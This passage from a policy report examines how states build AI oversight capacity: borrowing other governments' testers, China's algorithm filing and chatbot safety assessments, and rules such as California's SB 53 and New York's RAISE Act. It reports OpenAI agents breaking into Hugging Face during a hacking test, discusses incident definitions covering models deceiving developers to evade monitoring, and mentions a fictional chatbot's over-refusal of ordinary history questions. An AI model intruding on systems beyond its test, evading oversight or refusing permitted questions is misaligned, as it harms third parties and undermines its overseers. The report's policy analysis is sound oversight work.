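Relying on another government's testers is still usually better than relying on a developer alone because the testers have no model to sell, although the British institute's staff serve British ministers first.

### What a smaller state should build and borrow

A small state should borrow whatever works equally well in any country, but its own staff should have the skills to judge what it borrows.

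| Task | Build or borrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test software and general tasks | Borrow | Much of it is free, and other governments maintain it |
| Surveys of the evidence | Borrow | The *International AI Safety Report* does this well |
| Tests of closed models before release | Borrow | Few governments can get access |
| Tests in national languages | Build | Other countries may never do them |
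| Tests against the country's own public systems | Build | Only its own officials know these systems well |
| Judging other people's results | Build | Otherwise the government must take them on trust |
| Acting on a warning | Build | Someone has to protect hospitals and power stations |

Six testers on the middle rung of the British institute's pay scale would cost about £660,000 a year in salaries, and they wouldn't need a new institute to work in. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes how Australia used researchers from existing bodies for the second joint test, including Data61, the digital research arm of its national science agency. Joining such tests is a cheap way to train staff, and a small country can offer something in return. For the third test, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks and its knowledge of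 Kiswahili, and helped to analyse the hacking results.

Such a small team can't test everything. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. For example, if a government is deciding whether its tax office may use an AI agent, it should test whether that agent leaks taxpayers' data in the national language, which would help much more than another general hacking score.

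The team should practise on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once the team has downloaded them. For closed models, the official could negotiate an agreement with Britain or another member that specifies how soon results will arrive, who may see them and what the testers left out. A second agreement with a different government would help if the first partner became less willing to share, but it would help much less if the US government restricted a model again, because both partners could lose access on the same day.

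Once a year, the team could choose a published British result on an open-weight model and try to reproduce it without help. If the team's score is far lower than the published one and nobody can explain why, the government isn't yet ready to judge the results it borrows.

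## Requiring companies to file and pass tests: China

The Chinese government gets its information from developers, rather than relying on the test results that other governments choose to share. Companies must file many kinds of algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and put public chatbots through safety tests. This approach is closest to co-optation, since the companies do much of the testing but the regulator can keep a product off the market.

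The CAC knew very little about companies' algorithms when it began requiring filings in 2022. Officials in other countries might see its approach as a way to build competence without first hiring a hundred specialists. They would be right only if Chinese officials have learned to judge AI models and not just collected paperwork about them.

### Filing an algorithm

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives them in English. They cover algorithms that recommend or rank content, filter searches, assign jobs to workers such as delivery drivers, or generate content. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules define neither phrase, which gives the regulator a lot of room. The procedure has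 four steps:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company reports its name, the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. It also submits a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The regulator has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the filing. If they aren't, it must explain why.
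3. The company displays the number on its website or app.
4. The company reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 if it ends the service.

Under the written rules, officials check only that the filing is complete, and the service is already running when they see it. They can also conduct a separate security assessment, for which the company must provide technical help and data. The fine for failing to file is at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, which is little for a large company. The South China Morning Post mentions a more serious threat, that Chinese app stores may remove a product whose algorithm isn't registered.

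The public part of a filing contains very little information. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022. The social network Weibo described its list of popular searches as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could roughly have guessed. But screenshots in the registry's user manual showed that companies tell the regulator more than they tell the public. They must name each dataset used in training and its source, state whether the algorithm uses personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code.

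Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) followed in January 2023. They apply both to companies that offer such a service and to those that supply the technology behind it, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and again for its business products.

### What the generative AI measures added

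Article 17 of China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, requires providers of public services to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. This seems to add little to the existing procedure, but in practice the CAC created a second, much harder one. The best account of it is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024 about taking AI companies through the process.

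According to these lawyers, the older algorithm filing is largely a formality. A company with a public chatbot must then complete a separate filing for the model. It submits its own test results and gives accounts to the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can test the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

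A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office and tell users which model it runs on. The table shows how quickly both lists have grown. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

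| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services filed nationally | 748 | 1,245 |
| Apps and functions registered locally | 435 | 955 |

The older system has more entries. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on more than 6,000 records of generative models up to November 2025, most of which must be algorithm filings, since the two newer lists were still short. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doesn't appear to publish a running total of algorithm filings. In November 2026 it replaced its separate filing websites with a single one for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). This should at least reduce the confusion that the lawyers described.

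### One chatbot's assessment

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how a company should assess a generative model. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing and testing, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to follow it. It lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting subversion to breaching privacy.

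Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch Lantern, a fictional chatbot that reads and writes Chinese and English.

The company begins with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a random sample, and if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use the site. It finds 7% on one web forum, so it leaves the forum out. After filtering the rest, its staff read 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

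The company then prepares its test materials:

- a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated every week
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that Lantern should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups

It must update all three sets of questions every month. For the assessment itself, the company draws random samples from them. Lantern needs three attempts to pass:

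| Check | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 928 | 951 | 949 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 915 | 940 | 938 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | **276** | 294 | 290 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 9 | **27** | 12 |

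At first, Lantern answers too many questions it should refuse. After the engineers make it more cautious, it refuses to discuss ordinary Chinese history. The last two checks are useful together because a company can't pass both by making its chatbot refuse everything.

The company sends its self-assessment to the provincial office with the keyword list, test questions, data-labelling rules and user agreement. It also provides test accounts so that officials can ask Lantern their own questions. The company may have to retrain Lantern again before it gets a filing number. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing's officials had cut the average filing time there to two months by February 2026, partly by guiding companies individually. After the launch, the company has to repeat its self-assessment whenever it makes an important change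 to the model.

The pass mark covers all 31 risks together, so a company can do badly on one risk and still pass. If 50 of Lantern's 2,000 questions are about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. Lantern could answer all 25 badly and still score as high as 97.5%. The company also writes the questions and judges the answers, so it can choose easy questions unless someone competent reads them.

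### Who writes the standards and tests the models

China has no single equivalent of the British institute. Several state bodies share the technical work:

| Body | What it is | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity | Oversees the safety standards |
| China Electronics Standardization Institute | State standards institute | Comes first in the list of the standard's drafters |
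| CNCERT/CC | National team for internet emergencies | Comes second in the same list |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research body under the industry ministry | Runs a safety benchmark |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Runs a widely used evaluation platform and built a benchmark that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons |

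Government researchers, academics and company engineers all take part in this work. For example, ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that a CAICT report had four authors, with ties to the academy, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. They followed foreign research closely enough to cite a German institute's working paper on getting around safeguards. There seems to be no published figure for how many people test models for the CAC, or how many of them could get the best performance out of a new one. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some tests to other institutions, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which.

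Companies help write the standards that apply to them. The preface to the national standard names 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax. The others are universities, laboratories and state bodies, including a police ministry research institute. The preface names the individual drafters but not their employers, so outsiders can't tell who proposed the 90% pass mark.

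The state had already decided which content it wanted to prevent and needed companies mainly to explain what was practical. This seems different from the American accord of 2026, for which an executive circulated the first draft. CSET observes that the final standard is much more detailed than an earlier draft, for instance on personal information in training data, so company participation didn't simply weaken it. But some stricter provisions are optional, such as a check that the instructions for people who label safety data cover all 31 risks. CSET also questions how far officials can enforce the more demanding parts while companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

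#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association resembles a foreign testing institute mostly in name. It appeared in February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris, where an official programme called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as a network of existing institutions. The association's own website, quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, describes its job as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad.

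Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the association's emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. The association has at least provided a forum for discussing severe risks. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for weapons, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. The association appears to have no role in deciding whether a chatbot gets a filing number.

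### Political content and severe harms

The national standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, which gives a rough idea of what Chinese regulators care about.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
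| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| **Total** | **31** | **1,130** |

The company can divide the other 870 questions as it likes. The test is only partly political, since discrimination has the largest minimum and many governments also worry about fraud or privacy. But the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that officials focus on content when they test a model.

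The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A question about making a pathogen might fit under terrorism or danger to health, but a company could pass without asking one. The method would also measure such abilities poorly, because it checks only a chatbot's answers to questions.

The US tests of DeepSeek in 2025 suggest that content standards don't guarantee strong safeguards, even at a company that helped draft the national standard. But the testers ran the downloaded model, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its public service.

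*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a think tank report by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), draws on discussions of these priorities that three contributors had with people in the industry in Shanghai in July 2026. It found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, and gave relatively little attention to weapons and less to loss of control. Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority of their own. Several people blamed American chip restrictions for leaving them with less computing power for tests, though they also had an interest in having them lifted.

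Chinese officials have paid increasing attention to severe AI risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that TC260 had created a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes plans for standards on AI agents, which could include limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In September, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and biological risks, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its AI safety framework.

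These are mostly benchmarks, plans and warnings. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI, but AI Safety in China concluded that it created no new binding duties for developers. There appears to be no public evidence that a company must yet pass a test for biological or hacking ability to get a filing number. The filing duty covers only services for the public in China, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally without filing it.

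### Whether filing makes officials competent

Scholars disagree about how much control the system gives the CAC. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted by Bit Wise, reports that lawyers have observed many companies merely registering their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, also quoted there, argues that regulators have treated registration more like a licence, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. No company formally fails, but some may go through repeated rounds of changes while their competitors are already selling.

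This gives the CAC a great deal of leverage, but its officials may not understand the models. Sheehan and Du cite a report that, at a meeting in the system's early days, employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was considering limiting thorough checks to high-risk models.

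The workload has grown since then. The CAC completed 133 new filings in September and October 2026, or about three per working day. Provincial offices share the work, and many of the models may be simple, but officials seem unlikely to investigate each one thoroughly. The CAC also has to deal with products that break its rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that by July a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 of them, several times the number of services and apps on the two newer lists. The figure doesn't show how many had failed to file.

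Sheehan and Du make the best case that filing can build competence. Before the registry, they argue, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". A basic record of the important algorithms shows officials where they lack information and gives them grounds to demand more. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet. Many people thought those attempts were futile until officials had learned enough to make them work.

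Later events fit this argument fairly well. The first public filings in 2022 were usually a single page, while the 2025 standard specifies question banks, sample sizes and pass rates. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) notes that the registry became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. But better rules don't prove that the CAC's staff became more skilled, because researchers and companies wrote much of the technical detail.

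Filing has probably made Chinese officials better at judging chatbots' content. They have seen more than a thousand services, and when they send a model back after the company's own tests, they have presumably found something the company missed or chose to overlook. There is much less reason to think the CAC can judge whether a model could help someone attack a power station. Places like the Shanghai laboratory are more likely to have that ability, and filing did little to create it.

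Comparing the officials' findings with the companies' self-assessments would settle this more directly, but outsiders can't do that because the CAC publishes only successful filings, not rejected versions or the reasons for changes.

### What other states could copy

The algorithm registry would be the easiest part to adopt elsewhere. A parliament could require developers to file a short public description and a longer confidential one, including the sources of their training data. The Chinese rules require officials to keep companies' secrets, and other countries would need the same rule. A registry is also an inexpensive way to find out which companies exist. Researchers as well as officials have learned from China's how many organisations are building generative models.

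The split between filing a model and registering an app could also work in other legal systems. A state with ten testers could examine the few underlying models and let hundreds of apps register with a form. It would need an exception for apps that add a dangerous capability, such as an agent's ability to operate laboratory equipment, because a test of the underlying model might miss it.

Another country could keep the sampling method but replace the 31 risks with its own. It should set a separate pass mark for each serious risk, so that good answers about copyright can't make up for bad ones about explosives. It could also have its own staff judge a sample of the answers. A sponsored code could include all of this without any new law.

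Other countries would find it much harder to copy the power to delay a launch indefinitely. In the United States, a rule that chatbots must express approved values would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Courts in many other democracies would expect a regulator to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline, give reasons and allow appeals. Courts would be more likely to uphold a licence limited to dangerous abilities, but it would require skilled testers, and the registry was supposed to make the need for them less urgent.

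China's leverage also depends on its market size, which a small country can't copy. Even Apple went through the process. Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) lists Apple Intelligence, which runs on iPhones, among seven services that had completed filing by July.

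## Choosing rules that need little technical expertise

A state that lacks China's power over its market can still use low-expertise tools, which are rules that officials can check without being able to evaluate a model. They can do this by checking a date, doing simple arithmetic or making a phone call. For example, an official can see from the dates whether a company published its safety report before it released a model.

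Someone still has to understand the technology for these rules to do much good. That might be an employee, an insurer or a competitor, but whoever it is needs a reason to come forward.

| Tool | What the official must judge | Who supplies the missing expertise | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Whether the document exists and came out on time | Researchers, journalists and rivals who read it | Companies write vaguely |
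| Incident reports | Whether an event fits the definition, and when the company learned of it | The company, and sometimes the victim | The definition leaves out important events |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether a company punished someone for speaking | Employees | Too few people are covered |
| Computing threshold | Whether an estimate exceeds a number | The experts who chose the number | Training methods change |
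| Liability with compulsory insurance | Whether the company holds a valid policy | Courts and insurers | The harm is too large, rare or hard to trace |
| Purchasing conditions | Whether the supplier has met the contract | Outside evaluators and rival bidders | The government needs the product more than the company needs the sale |

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have put several of these tools into law. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence for public bodies to check.

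New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. They differ more in how the state can respond.

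| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can revise the details | The Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | The new office, by making rules |
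| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The federal government opposes such laws but hasn't overridden them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can implicitly override state ones. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and no court appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

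Congress could go further with H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still set conditions on their own purchases and apply general laws, presumably including ordinary liability. But in November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. Because Congress might block new state rules on publication and incident reporting, state officials should not rely on those rules alone.

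### Making companies publish

Most of SB 53's publication duties have deadlines. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, publish any changes within 30 days, and issue a transparency report for each new frontier model. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before its full safety report in 2025, British parliamentarians could only complain. An official enforcing SB 53 could establish a similar breach by comparing the model's release date with the report's.

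It is much harder to tell whether the documents are any good. According to a legislative analysis reproduced in California Compute (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and then follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove anything precise from it.

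OpenAI's critics raised this problem within weeks, alleging in February 2026 that the company had released a model without following its own framework. The allegation remains unproven. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous. If the criteria were ambiguous, an official would need to know a lot about AI to decide who was right.

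A government can reduce this problem by requiring specific facts instead of general descriptions. It could require a company's framework to state how many days outside testers get with each model, who the testers are, and which executive can stop a release. A company could still make poor choices, but its rivals and customers could compare them, and an official could later check whether the testers got the stated number of days.

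### Incident reports with deadlines

Incident reports are meant to alert the government to problems it couldn't have found itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This looks like the kind of event a reporting law is for, but California said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. California, New York and Illinois, which has a similar law, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of these at once:

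- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

OpenAI's agents arguably met the second condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Whether they deceived OpenAI is less clear. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in caused no injuries and only limited financial harm. They also point out that the law requires a report only if an event shows increased risk, but often nobody can tell whether it does without the details the report is supposed to provide.

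The definition therefore requires an expert judgement, even though the tool appears to need little expertise, and the company makes that judgement first. A better trigger for reporting would be an event that a non-specialist can recognise, such as "the developer's AI system entered someone else's computer without permission". That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the similar ones that Anthropic disclosed. It would miss a model that sabotaged its developer's own network, so the law would need a few more triggers of the same kind. It would also cover some trivial cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a wide definition is reasonable when the report itself is short, and that companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports.

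SB 53's reports may be too short to answer many questions about an incident. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. LaRoche (2026) adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep. A duty to preserve all records of an incident for a year would be easy to write and fairly easy to check. The records would also help officials establish when the company discovered the problem, which they need to know to enforce any deadline.

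Victims can fill some of the gaps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. Both states let members of the public report incidents, so a hacked company can report an attack without waiting for the developer to do so.

Outside specialists could help too, and Arnold and Llerena credit them with many of the best questions about the break-in. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law (bill text published by Sidley). Some secrecy is needed to protect security details, but publishing redacted reports would let the state use outside expertise without paying for it.

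Outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting system works. California's emergency office must produce anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027, and there appears to be no public count of reports or penalties before then. New York's system has not started.

### Protecting people who speak up

An employee may know which test the company skipped and where to find the email about it. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for the employee to tell the government. If the company then dismisses or demotes the employee, a court has to decide whether it did so in retaliation, a question employment judges deal with all the time.

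After the Hugging Face break-in, an anonymous OpenAI insider wrote that related incidents "have been happening for a while", according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai. An anonymous claim in a newsletter is weak evidence, but an official with the power to demand documents would know from it to request documents on every earlier incident.

SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its early supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system, may not qualify.

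A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each person who knows about a concealed problem has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the law makes it safe for *n* of them to speak, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

This probability is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. Real employees influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, a government gains more by covering everyone who works at a developer, including contractors, than by strengthening protection for a small safety team.

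The official also has to act on the tip. A message that the company "under-elicited the bio evals" means little to someone who has never run one. The official would avoid much of this difficulty by asking the employee which document to request and what it should contain.

### Thresholds based on training computation

Training computation is an attractive way to decide which models a law covers, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody has yet tested what the model can do. A common approximation is

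training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes about

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

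This is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but only about a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53. The model would therefore have extra duties under the AI Act but none under SB 53.

An official can also check the company's figure against its bills for chip time. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, this training run would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 69 days. A company that reported a tenth of the computation but paid for all of that chip time would need to explain the difference.

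The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the smaller parameter count and gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below both lines. An official who used the larger count would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the European line.

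A low count also doesn't make a model safe. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than leading American models.

The count has become a poorer guide to ability as training methods have changed. Developers now put a lot of computation into reinforcement learning after the original training run. SB 53 counts this later computation, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The model with 200 billion parameters would therefore cross California's line if its developer spent another 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on later training. But a model produces many practice answers during reinforcement learning, and engineers could reasonably disagree about how much of that work counts as training. Developers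 can also train a small model on a large one's answers, so that the small model benefits from computation that may not appear in its own total.

The total also leaves out the computing a finished model does when it answers, which made a large difference in the British hacking tests.

As efficiency improves, a computation threshold also gradually covers fewer models of a given ability. If the computation needed for that ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

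Spending is another possible measure. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Accountants can check spending, but falling costs would weaken this measure in much the same way, and a company might move some spending to a subsidiary. A law could cover developers that cross either threshold, making both harder to avoid.

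### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability rules let a government put off assessing safety until someone has been harmed. The victim sues, each side calls its own experts, and the court decides whether the developer was careless. If the law also requires insurance, an insurer has to estimate the risk in advance, and an official only has to check that the developer has a policy.

Suppose an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year that a model will cause $1 billion of damage. It would need to charge a premium of at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would fall to $2 million, so the developer could save up to $8 million a year by convincing the insurer that the safeguards worked. The insurer would then have a good reason to hire people who could judge whether they did.

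Nuclear power offers a precedent. Since 1957, US law has required operators of commercial reactors to carry liability insurance, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants. The same law limits how much operators must pay after an accident, partly because no private insurer would cover the worst possible accident.

If an AI developer's insurance policy pays at most $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Insurers also have little experience of serious AI accidents to base premiums on. A victim may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, particularly if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

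Like private regulation, insurance works best for frequent harms such as fraud. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires insurance. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), California's legislature gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed.

Courts also need help to judge carelessness. In September 2026 California enacted a version of SB 813, the bill on private certifiers, without the firm protection from lawsuits for certified developers that had worried critics. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that an audit under the law is relevant to a developer's liability but doesn't settle it.

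Judges routinely compensate victims of past accidents, but deciding whether a future model would be too dangerous to build requires much the same knowledge as a testing institute has. Courts can't always avoid that question. In November, four nonprofits asked one to stop the development of advanced AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, as Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announces.

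### Conditions on government purchasing

A government can set conditions on what it buys without passing a law that binds the whole industry. It could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had submitted it to outside testers, reported all break-ins by its AI systems and promised to tell the government about any new ones within three days. A procurement officer would only need to check the documents, and losing bidders would have a strong reason to report any false ones the winner submitted.

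Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies in March 2026 to make sure that the state's AI purchases protect civil rights and privacy (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Conditions about catastrophic risk would be a natural addition, and H.R. 9925 in its original form would still allow them.

A developer is more likely to accept a government's purchasing conditions if the contract is large relative to its revenue. A government that spends $50 million a year with a company whose revenue is $50 billion accounts for a thousandth of its sales, and the company may prefer to lose the contract. Several governments that set the same conditions would have more influence. If the company still refuses, the government's own staff have to use a worse model, so the ministry depends on the company for its daily work as well as for its oversight of AI.

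Governments can also use their purchasing power for aims that have little to do with safety, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such disputes would be easier to recognise if governments published the same conditions for every supplier in advance.

### Do simple rules catch the wrong things?

Critics of simple rules have good evidence. The computing threshold leaves out some insecure models, and California's incident rule missed the most prominent AI accident of its first year. Simple rules also need experts to choose and revise their numbers and definitions.

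California's experience shows how slowly rules can be revised. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom ordered a review of the incident definition in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The resulting recommendations, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond broader incident reporting to include standards set by the state and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

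*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on this work and that Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, also wants to put "full incident reporting" into law. But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, nearly eighteen months after the break-in. New York's office will be able to revise its rules sooner if the financial regulator that runs it can find people who know what to change.

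These experts are scarce, and companies want to hire them too. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. Nothing suggests that this affected their advice, but a state that consults experts only while drafting a law may find them working for the companies when the law needs changing.

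The best reply to the critics is that a government has to enforce its rules with the officials it has. Suppose 20 new models in a year deserve attention. A precise rule about dangerous abilities would cover 18 of them, but officials who can't test models would recognise only two. A crude rule about computation would cover 12, and the officials would identify 11 of those from company records. They would therefore find nine more models under the crude rule, even though it covers six fewer.

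A crude rule might also cover 15 harmless models. That matters little if companies only have to file a two-page report for each. But if they have to wait a month before each release, the rule causes a total of 15 months of needless delay and gives them a strong reason to fight it. Crude rules are therefore a good way to decide who must publish, report or talk to a tester, but a poor way to decide whose model is too dangerous to release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

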